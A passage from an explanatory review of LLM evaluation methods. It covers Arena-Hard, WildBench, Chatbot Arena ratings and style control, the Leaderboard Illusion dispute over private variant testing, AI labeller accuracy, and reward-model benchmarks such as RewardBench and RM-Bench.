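GPT-4 Turbo next gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than 6 points and topics that averaged less than 5, which left just over 500 topics. They picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each. The selection cost about $500.

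This scale gives a low score to a greeting such as "hi" and a high score to a request for a mathematical proof. It did pick out prompts that distinguish models. In a test with 50 prompts at each score, a strong model's lead over a weaker one grew as the score rose. The scale also tilts the benchmark towards technical work, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Lin and colleagues classified more than 57% of the prompts as coding or debugging.

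The opponent in this first version, v0.1, is GPT-4 as of March 2023, and the usual judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge has to write its own answer before it looks at the other two. It then compares all three, corrects mistakes, considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and gives one of five verdicts: either side is much better, either side is slightly better, or the two are tied. It judges every prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts.

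The grades matter because a heavy loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a public record of verdicts on 72 models, uses a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, which comes from averaging two five-level verdicts, one for each order of the answers. A slight win is worth 0.75 and a heavy loss 0. If a model narrowly wins six prompts and badly loses four, with the same verdict in both orders, its plain win rate is 60%, but its graded score is (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0)/10 = 45%. If the judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, the two verdicts average to 0.5.

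Li and colleagues compute their own scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and converting the results back into a win rate against the opponent. This step changes little by itself when every model faces the same opponent, but it lets them add terms for style, much as Dubois and colleagues did for length. They control for the answer's length and its densities of headers, bold text and lists.

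Style control was tested by telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write in more detail or to use more formatting. Without style control, asking for more detail raised the model's score from 44.5 to 53.5, while asking for more formatting barely changed it (44.9). With style control, the ordinary version scored 41.7, the detailed version 39.8 and the formatted version 34.9. Turning style control on or off can therefore change a model's score by 10 points or more, so a score is hard to interpret without a note on which setting was used.

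Li and colleagues resampled the comparisons to estimate uncertainty and reported an interval around every score. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the model pairs in their test, slightly more than AlpacaEval 2 and almost four times as many as MT-Bench. But the 20 models in that test ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, and two copies of one model trained on different preference data will usually differ less than those models did.

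Version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto appeared in spring 2025. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, dates the last data update to 1 May 2025 on its *Arena-Hard-Auto* page. The new version has 500 hard prompts, mainly on software engineering and maths, and adds 250 creative writing prompts. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's code repository, the hard prompts are new and the judges are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

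The two parts have separate opponents and separate rankings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces both, with style control on:

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 86.8 (−0.9/+1.3) | 92.4 (−1.1/+1.0) |
| o3-mini, high effort | 66.1 (−1.8/+2.0) | 55.5 (−2.9/+2.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 (−1.9/+2.1) | 75.7 (−2.9/+2.2) |
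| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.3 (−2.2/+2.3) | 50.0 (−2.7/+2.9) |
| Opponent | 50.0 (o3-mini) | 50.0 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The opponents have no interval because they score 50 by definition. In the third row, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 25 points higher on creative writing than on hard problems. Part of that gap may come from the difference in opponents, since it faced Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing and o3-mini on hard problems.

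### WildBench

Lin and colleagues wanted a test that looked more like everyday use. They took English conversations of up to five turns from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. To avoid near-copies, they removed queries that closely resembled another and used only the last conversation from each device. GPT-4 Turbo and two Claude 3 models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped tasks that all three rated easy. They then drew 1,500 tasks at random, of which 1,024 remained after human review. The average query is 979 characters long, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval.

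Each task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which Lin and colleagues compiled from suggestions by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and then reviewed. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. The checklist for that task includes questions about the length, the language and the history. A judge with a checklist is less able to reward an answer merely for sounding good, and Lin and colleagues found that the judge agreed less with human votes when they removed the checklists.

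GPT-4 Turbo uses the checklist in two ways. For WB-Reward, it compares the model's answer with an opponent's and awards 1 for much better, 0.5 for slightly better, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for slightly worse and -1 for much worse. WB-Reward is the average over three opponents of very different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. For WB-Score, the judge grades the answer alone from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, so that a barely acceptable answer counts as 0. Their leaderboard scales up both metrics, so an average grade of 7.5 appears as 50.

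They correct for length bias with a simple rule instead of a regression. If the winner is only slightly better and its answer is more than $K$ characters longer than the loser's, the win becomes a tie. They recommend $K = 500$. The cutoff is crude, since a slight win counts in full at 499 extra characters and becomes a tie at 501, but anyone can check by hand how the rule affected a given verdict.

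Running WB-Score took about ten minutes and $5 in 2024, and WB-Reward cost three to four times as much. Lin and colleagues report scores without confidence intervals in their results table, so readers cannot tell whether a lead of one or two points reflects a real difference between models.

### Why the scores do not belong in one table

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Each verdict |
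|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with follow-ups | None | GPT-4 | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels, both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard | 500 | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five levels |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, creative | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Five levels |
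| WildBench, WB-Reward | 1,024 | Three models | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 1,024 | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Grade from 1 to 10 |

Two scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable, and this is easier to miss than the difference between an MT-Bench grade and an Arena-Hard win rate.

Changing the judge is enough to spoil such a comparison. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same AlpacaEval answers, always with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Each row gives the win rates of four evaluated models under one judge:

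| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4 | 32.7 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 28.2 | 20.5 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 28.9 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order. But if one paper reports Mistral Large at 45.5 and another reports Claude 3 Opus at 40.4, a reader who combines them gets the order wrong. Comparisons within one row are sound, at least for models this far apart.

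The choice of opponent affects the score just as much. With the same answers and the same judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a WB-Reward of −19.0 against GPT-4 Turbo, 31.9 against Claude 3 Haiku and 50.2 against Llama-2-70B-chat.

The gain from training also depends on the opponent, because the same improvement changes the win rate by different amounts depending on where the model starts. An improvement that adds 0.5 to the model term in the regression above raises a win rate of 50% to 62%, but a win rate of 10% only to about 15%. Tsai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the labeller of a smaller Llama model's training data. With the cheaper labeller, the smaller model kept 62% of the LC gain when measured against GPT-4o, but 45% when measured against an older GPT-4. A claim that synthetic data from a cheap model gives "most of the benefit" could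 therefore be true or false depending on the opponent.

Dubois and colleagues' regression partly solves this problem. Once it has coefficients for every model on the leaderboard, it can predict the win rate between any two of them, so researchers can change the opponent afterwards. This works only for verdicts from the same judge on the same instructions.

The judge's instructions can vary too. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) creates eight setups for Arena-Hard's judge by combining two sets of criteria with two output formats, each with or without a preamble on scope. All eight use the same five verdict labels, so readers could not tell from the final score which setup a tester had used. They can check if a paper prints the judge's prompt in full, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does for Arena-Hard.

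### Where these benchmarks stand in 2026

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard still appear in new alignment papers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports both, with raw and length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval. *SP^2DPO* uses Arena-Hard, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* uses Arena-Hard 2.0 to test models trained with reasoning judges.

Departures from the standard setup are common. Tsai and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2.0 results with GPT-4o as the judge and with GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 as opponents. They disclose this and say that their runs date from 2024. Their tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached an LC win rate of 45.3% against GPT-4o, which has no known relation to SimPO's 44.7%, although the two figures are close.

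Papers use the name "Arena-Hard v2.0" even more loosely, so a reader who finds it in a 2026 results table has to check what it refers to in that paper. *SPARD* (2026) uses the creative writing prompts with GPT-4o as the judge and, apparently, OpenAI's o1 as the opponent instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also quotes a 98.6% correlation with human rankings that Li and colleagues measured on the first version, with other prompts and another judge. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses the name for a rubric that grades single responses from 1 to 10 for creativity, relevance and language, with no opponent. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* describes the 750 prompts as evenly split between technical and creative tasks, but 500 are technical and 250 are creative.

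Whether these benchmarks still separate strong models depends on the benchmark and on how strong the models are. MT-Bench could not separate most of the leading models of April 2024, and its 80 questions have not become harder since. On Arena-Hard v0.1, Stanford AIMS Lab's record lists two OpenAI reasoning models from September 2024 at 0.79 and 0.78, followed by eight models between 0.72 and 0.67. Three of those eight are within 0.002 of each other, which is too close for any test with 500 prompts to rank them reliably.

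Version 2.0 reset the scale with stronger opponents, but top scores are already close to the maximum. On creative writing, o3 scores 92.4, so models released since April 2025 can beat it by less than 8 points. A model with a model term 0.5 higher than o3's would score about 95, a gain of 3 points, whereas the same increase would add 12 points in the middle of the scale. The hard prompts leave more room for improvement, with o3 at 86.8.

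AlpacaEval 2 is less useful for comparing the strongest models, because its instructions are simple and GPT-4o had already passed its baseline model by mid-2024, with a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 57.5%. There is little evidence for WildBench, because Lin and colleagues' published scores stop with models from mid-2024, when the best WB-Score was 65.3.

Most experiments on preference data use much smaller models, which score far below the maximum. Before training, Tsai and colleagues' Llama model had an LC win rate of 31.7% against GPT-4o, and their Mistral model had one of 6.8%. Improvements are harder to detect when win rates are very low. An improvement that raises a model's win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal opponent would raise a 5% win rate against a far stronger opponent to only about 8%. Two copies of a model, one trained on human data and the other on synthetic data,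 can then look equal because both lose nearly every comparison. An opponent of roughly their own strength therefore gives a more sensitive test.

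## Human voting and how automatic benchmarks are checked against it

Designers of chat benchmarks usually defend their model judges by showing that the resulting ranking resembles a human one, nearly always Chatbot Arena's. The site opened in April 2023 as an academic project. It was called LMArena when it announced $150 million of funding in January 2026, and is now called Arena. It reports more than 82 million votes.

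### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that mention a model's name or its developer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and most were short, with 1.3 turns on average.

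Unlike a hired labeller, an Arena voter usually judges answers to their own question. They know what they wanted, but they may not notice a factual error. However, Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Some models are compared with stronger opponents than others, so plain win rates would be unfair. Arena therefore fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, assigning one strength $\xi$ to each language model instead of one reward to each response.

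The fit weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site draws that pair of models. If the site draws one pair twice as often as another, each vote on the more frequent pair counts half as much.

Arena publishes these strengths on the Elo scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected win rate is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

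A lead of 100 points gives $1/(1+10^{-0.25}) \approx 0.64$, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time and the lower-rated model about 36%, if a tie counts as half a win for each.

Every rating has a confidence interval. In 2024, Arena set a model's rank to one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now gives each model a unique rank and adds a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. For models with similar scores, the spread is more useful than the rank.

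### Style control

People, like model judges, tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 the group then running the site tried to separate this preference from the rest of the rating. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds four terms to the regression, much as AlpacaEval's length correction adds one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} c_k z_k\Big)$$

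The four features $z_k$, with coefficients $c_k$, compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalised. Before normalisation, a 20-token gap gives a length feature of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

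Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent appeal of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

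The correction moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Like AlpacaEval's correction, the regression can wrongly attribute gains from better content to length. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials.

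Arena has since used the same method for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and it has counted the votes from these comparisons since May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the model on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. Arena added a regression term for each bias.

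### Rank correlation with Arena

To check an automatic benchmark, researchers take a set of models, rank them by benchmark score and by Arena score, and compute how closely the two orders agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. With nine models, one swap of neighbours costs 2/120, or about 0.017.

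*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a benchmark in which models debate each other before a panel of other models, and compared it with existing benchmarks. The comparison used nine models from the Arena's top 30, ranging from Llama-2-70B-Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, each with more than 10,000 votes and chosen to represent the popular model families. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) used 23 models and the Arena ranking of 18 April 2025. It proposed AlignEval, which ranks models by how well they judge answers instead of how well they write them.

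| Benchmark | Zhao and colleagues, nine models | Liu and colleagues, Arena with style control | Liu and colleagues, Arena without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.829 | – | – |
| AlpacaEval, raw | – | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.821 | 0.746 | 0.815 |
| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.857 | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | – | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | – | 0.856 | 0.847 |
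| AlignEval, Claude labels | – | 0.885 | 0.848 |

For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues had reported 98.6% at its release. None of these numbers has to be a mistake for them to disagree.

Part of the disagreement is chance. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.86 from nine models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.97. Arena-Hard's lead over length-controlled AlpacaEval in the nine-model column is equivalent to about two swaps of adjacent models in the ranking. With nine models and no ties, $\rho$ can only take values 1/60 apart, but all three figures in that column fall between those values. Either some models tied, or Zhao and colleagues computed these correlations on a different number of models.

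The choice of models has a larger effect on the correlation. Liu and colleagues found lower correlations than the benchmarks' developers had reported at release, especially for AlpacaEval, and suspected that this was because the models they tested were stronger and so harder to rank. AlpacaEval misplaced some models by a wide margin. Llama-3.1-405B ranked 22nd on Arena and Gemma-2-9B ranked 74th, but Gemma-2-9B had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 44.9% compared with 39.2%.

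Arena also has no single ranking to correlate with. Zhao and colleagues used only English votes. When Liu and colleagues changed only Arena's style control, raw AlpacaEval's correlation moved by 0.08. The votes also change over time, since the converted chats that Arena now counts tend to have longer and harder prompts. Comparing published correlations therefore requires knowing the model set, date and style setting behind each one.

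### What a high correlation leaves open

A benchmark can correlate almost perfectly with Arena and still misrank the only two models a researcher wants to compare. If it ranks 23 models in Arena's order except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is still 0.999. Those neighbours could be two copies of one model, one trained on human preference data and the other on synthetic data.

Liu and colleagues report a similar pair. Arena ranked Llama-3-8B seven places above its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, but the successor was ahead on all ten benchmark scores they collected. Arena's order may be wrong, because models this close can easily have overlapping confidence intervals. Still, even benchmarks that correlated with the human ranking at around 0.9 contradicted it on these closely related models.

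A high correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark measures what voters care about. Liu and colleagues found that IFEval had the highest correlation of any single benchmark with the style-controlled ranking, at 0.919. IFEval uses a program, not a judge, to check whether answers obey explicit instructions. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so almost any test of a varied set of models will correlate with human votes. Differences in general ability can't produce the same agreement when the comparison is between two copies of one model, because the copies share most of their abilities.

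Some evidence suggests that rankings can agree poorly when the models are more similar. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared average scores on five academic benchmarks with helpfulness scores from a reward model. The correlation was 0.33 among models with at least 30 billion parameters and 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.17, among those with at least 70 billion. The benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, and the preferences were simulated, so these numbers do not carry over to AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. They are still a reason to distrust a correlation calculated across a much wider range of models.

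To validate a benchmark more convincingly for comparisons of synthetic and human data, researchers could collect human votes on many pairs of fine-tuned copies of a model and count how often the benchmark picks the same winner.

### The dispute over Arena's own ranking

These checks assume that Arena's ranking is sound. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that it was distorted. They examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

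The Leaderboard Illusion mainly criticized private testing, which let a developer enter several anonymous variants of a model, look at the scores and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, while academic labs tested none. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several tends to be too high, even if the variants are equally good.

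To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

They also objected to how the site shared out votes and retired models:

- On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all comparisons. For Reka, a small company, the maximum was 3.3%.
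- By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
- The site had officially retired 47 models, but they counted 205 that it had in effect removed without notice. Of those 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

Fine-tuning a model on more Arena data can raise its score on Arena-Hard. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in the fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%.

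LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. It pointed out that the rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It also objected that Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge and 500 fixed prompts, cannot show how training on Arena data would affect a human-vote ranking. The objection is fair, but the result is still a reason for caution when using Arena-Hard to compare models trained on different data.

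LMArena was right that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped. Their 17-point gap predicts a win rate of 52.4%, and chance easily explains it, since the intervals extend about 21 points either side. It is less clear whether chance explains the 38-point gap between the two different versions. Their intervals also overlap, but if the errors are independent, the 95% margin for the difference is about 34 points, which is smaller than the gap.

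The two sides disagreed most about how much a developer gains by picking the best variant. The April 2025 paper puts the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objects that the simulation merely drew scores from a bell curve whose width the critics had chosen. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The gain depends on how many votes each variant gets. If 27 identical variants each had an interval of ±21 points, the best score would on average be a little over 20 points too high. Real differences between variants would add to the gain, but that part reflects voters' preferences, and LMArena considers it harmless.

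LMArena and its critics disagreed about data shares partly because they categorized open models differently. LMArena compared its own figure of 40.9% for open models with the critics' 8.8%, which covered only fully open-source models. Adding the critics' 29.7% for open-weight models brings their total to 38.5%, within three points of LMArena's.

Several rules have since changed. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. In December 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* still gave higher-scoring models a greater chance of appearing. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) described the chances as typically equal, with exceptions such as showing new or leading models more often. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough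 new votes after release.

Arena has not adopted the critics' first recommendation, to publish every score. Under the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw any of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept its central claim when it appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, though the abstract no longer named Meta. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company earns its money by selling evaluations to customers that include model developers.

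### Why research models rarely get a ranking

A team that trains two copies of a small model on different preference data can seldom have Arena's voters compare them. Arena's current rules allow only "first-party foundation models" that are generally available worldwide. The rules do not define that phrase, but a university's fine-tuned copy of someone else's model seems unlikely to qualify. The April 2026 rules had no such condition, and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a research model of this kind, was 119th in the ranking that Liu and colleagues used. Arena does still accept small models. In September 2026 it added Granite models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but they came from a company, IBM.

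Even without that condition, Arena's requirements are hard to meet in an experiment that may last a few weeks. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, and a model that Arena reaches through an API must stay online for at least 30 days after it is listed. Many votes would also provide little information, because a small model would lose to most other models.

Arena has offered an automatic alternative, AutoEvals, since July 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals rank models with reward models based on users' votes. The resulting scores are predictions of human votes and need the same validation on close pairs as any other automatic benchmark.

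A research team can more easily run a small vote of its own, as Lee and colleagues did, by showing people the two copies' answers side by side, so that every vote compares those two copies. If the copies differed by 38 Arena points, the better one would win about 55.4% of the time, and about 320 votes at that rate would be just enough for a 95% interval to exclude 50%.

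## Reward-model benchmarks and labeller accuracy

A research team can partly assess preference data before it has a finished chat model, either by checking how often an AI labeller's choices match people's or by training a reward model on the data and testing that model. Both methods cost much less than training and judging a chat model, but neither directly measures how well the final model will write.

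### Labeller accuracy

Labeller accuracy is the share of pairs on which an AI labeller agrees with the human label. Lee and colleagues first turn the labeller's graded label into a plain choice, so 0.6 and 0.4 become a vote for the first response. They then count the matches:

$$z_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{\mathrm{AI}}_{i,j} = p^{H}_i\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{\mathrm{AI}}_{i,j}$ is the probability that the labeller gives to response $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^{H}_i$ is the response the person chose. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. A label of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99, although they affect a reward model differently if it is trained on the graded labels, as Lee and colleagues' reward models were.

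With its best prompts, PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. For summaries, it helped to have the model explain its reasoning before choosing. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not: with eight of them, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 69.8%. The size of the labeller mattered more than most changes to the prompt:

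| Labeller | Agreement with people on summaries | Chose the same position after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

The last column is the share of pairs on which the labeller picked the same position, first or second, in both orders. On those pairs, its choice depended on the order, not the summaries. Averaging the two orders removes this bias but often leaves a label close to 0.5.

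### What disagreement among people hides

The human label in this formula is one person's opinion, and people often disagree. Two labellers of Reddit summaries agree on 72% of pairs, from which we estimated earlier that each picks the better summary about 83% of the time. If an AI labeller is right with probability $q$ and its mistakes are independent of the person's, the two agree with probability $0.83q + 0.17(1-q)$. An AI labeller as accurate as a person would then score 72%, one that is right 90% of the time would score 76%, and a perfect one would score 83%, only 11 points above the human-level labeller.

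Human and model errors are probably not independent. If people and the model both favour longer answers, they agree more often without being right more often. Lee and colleagues' labeller agreed with the crowdworkers who judged Anthropic's helpfulness data on 69% of pairs, while Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63%. The model may have judged better than the researchers, or it may have shared more of the crowdworkers' tastes, and labeller accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

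Measured accuracy also depends on the choice of test pairs. Lee and colleagues compared their labeller's 78.0% accuracy with an agreement rate of 73–77% between people, and concluded that the labeller did well. But they measured the 78.0% only on summary pairs where the person was highly confident. Such pairs are usually easier, so people would probably agree more often on them too.

*AlpacaFarm* compared model-simulated and human labellers by measuring how often each agreed with the majority vote of three people. The simulated labellers agreed 65% of the time, and another person agreed 66% of the time. The 2023 paper attributes the 65% to a single GPT-4 prompt in one place and to the pool of 13 simulated labellers in another, where it gives 68% for one of the GPT-4 prompts. On either account, the simulated labellers agreed with the majority about as often as another person did.

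Under the same simple assumptions, a person who matches the majority 66% of the time is right about 74% of the time, and the majority is right about 83% of the time. So even here, a flawless labeller would lose about 17 points because of mistakes in the human labels.

Two labellers with similar accuracy can also produce very different data. *AlpacaFarm* measured how often a fresh label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source. The rate was 35% for people and 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 disagreed with people about as often as people disagreed with each other, but it made largely the same choices every time, so its mistakes would not average out.

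Agreement can also fall while a labeller's underlying preferences stay the same. For training, *AlpacaFarm* flipped a quarter of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency, which would lower 65% agreement to 57.5%.

A developer can raise labeller accuracy by choosing easier pairs. In a common recipe, a model writes $N$ responses to each prompt, and the best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. The two differ more in quality when $N$ is large, so a labeller should find them easier to tell apart. But Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show in theory that a large $N$ leaves the dataset with few comparisons between middling responses, so the reward model learns less about how to rank them. They recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, and often a smaller one when labels are cheap and data is plentiful,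 as is usual with an AI labeller.

### Four benchmarks for reward models

A reward-model benchmark contains prompts with responses that the benchmark's makers have already ranked. The reward model scores each response separately, and it gets a prompt right if the top-ranked response has the highest score, with no judge involved.

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used reward-model benchmark. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the chat pairs come from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with labels checked by hand. The hard chat group includes pairs designed to mislead, and the reasoning group includes correct and buggy versions of the same program. The safety group tests whether the model prefers a refusal only when refusing is right.

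Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *RewardBench 2*. Each prompt normally has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter "u"), maths, safety, focus and ties. Focus tests whether the model prefers an answer that stays on topic. About 70% of the prompts come from previously unpublished real conversations, and the team checked that none overlapped with twenty common benchmarks.

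Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on the new version than on the old one. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the right response above three wrong ones. A reward model that ranks the right response above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Because the comparisons share the right response, the true figure would be somewhat higher, but still well below 90%.

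The ties domain has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 3.2 and "brown" 3.0. An ordinary accuracy test would find no problem because both correct answers outscore "brown", but "red" beats "green" by 1.8 while "green" beats "brown" by only 0.2. Reinforcement learning on such scores would train a chat model to say "red" every time.

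In most of *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote both the good and the bad response to each prompt, and the bad one contains a subtle error. Earlier benchmarks often took the good response from a strong model and the bad one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* has roughly 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety.

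Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both answers have the same style. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the three "hard" ones.

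One reward model gave a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that people would be about equally likely to prefer the correct explanation or its faulty copy, and would prefer the longer wrong explanation to the correct one 54% of the time.

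In October 2024 the leading reward model averaged 70.1% accuracy on *RM-Bench*. On the hard comparisons, a state-of-the-art model scored as low as 46.6%, which is worse than guessing.

*JudgeBench* (2024) mainly tests language models as judges, but it can also test reward models. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 350 difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, labelled by correctness rather than human preference. Judges see each pair in both orders. Reward models scored 59–64%, and GPT-4o was often barely better than chance. With 350 pairs, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, so these scores hardly separate the best reward model from the worst.

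| Benchmark | Size | What makes a response better | Format | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 prompts | Hand-checked preference, correctness or safety | One of two | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Mostly correctness, with safety and focus | One of four, except ties | 25% |
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts | Correctness or safety, across styles | One of two, nine times | 50% |
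| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Correctness | One of two | 50% |

These benchmarks favour checkable answers. A dataset that trains a reward model to recognise correct code will do well on them, but they barely measure whether a dataset improves a model's ability to recognise tact or good prose style.

### Reward models trained on human and AI-assisted data

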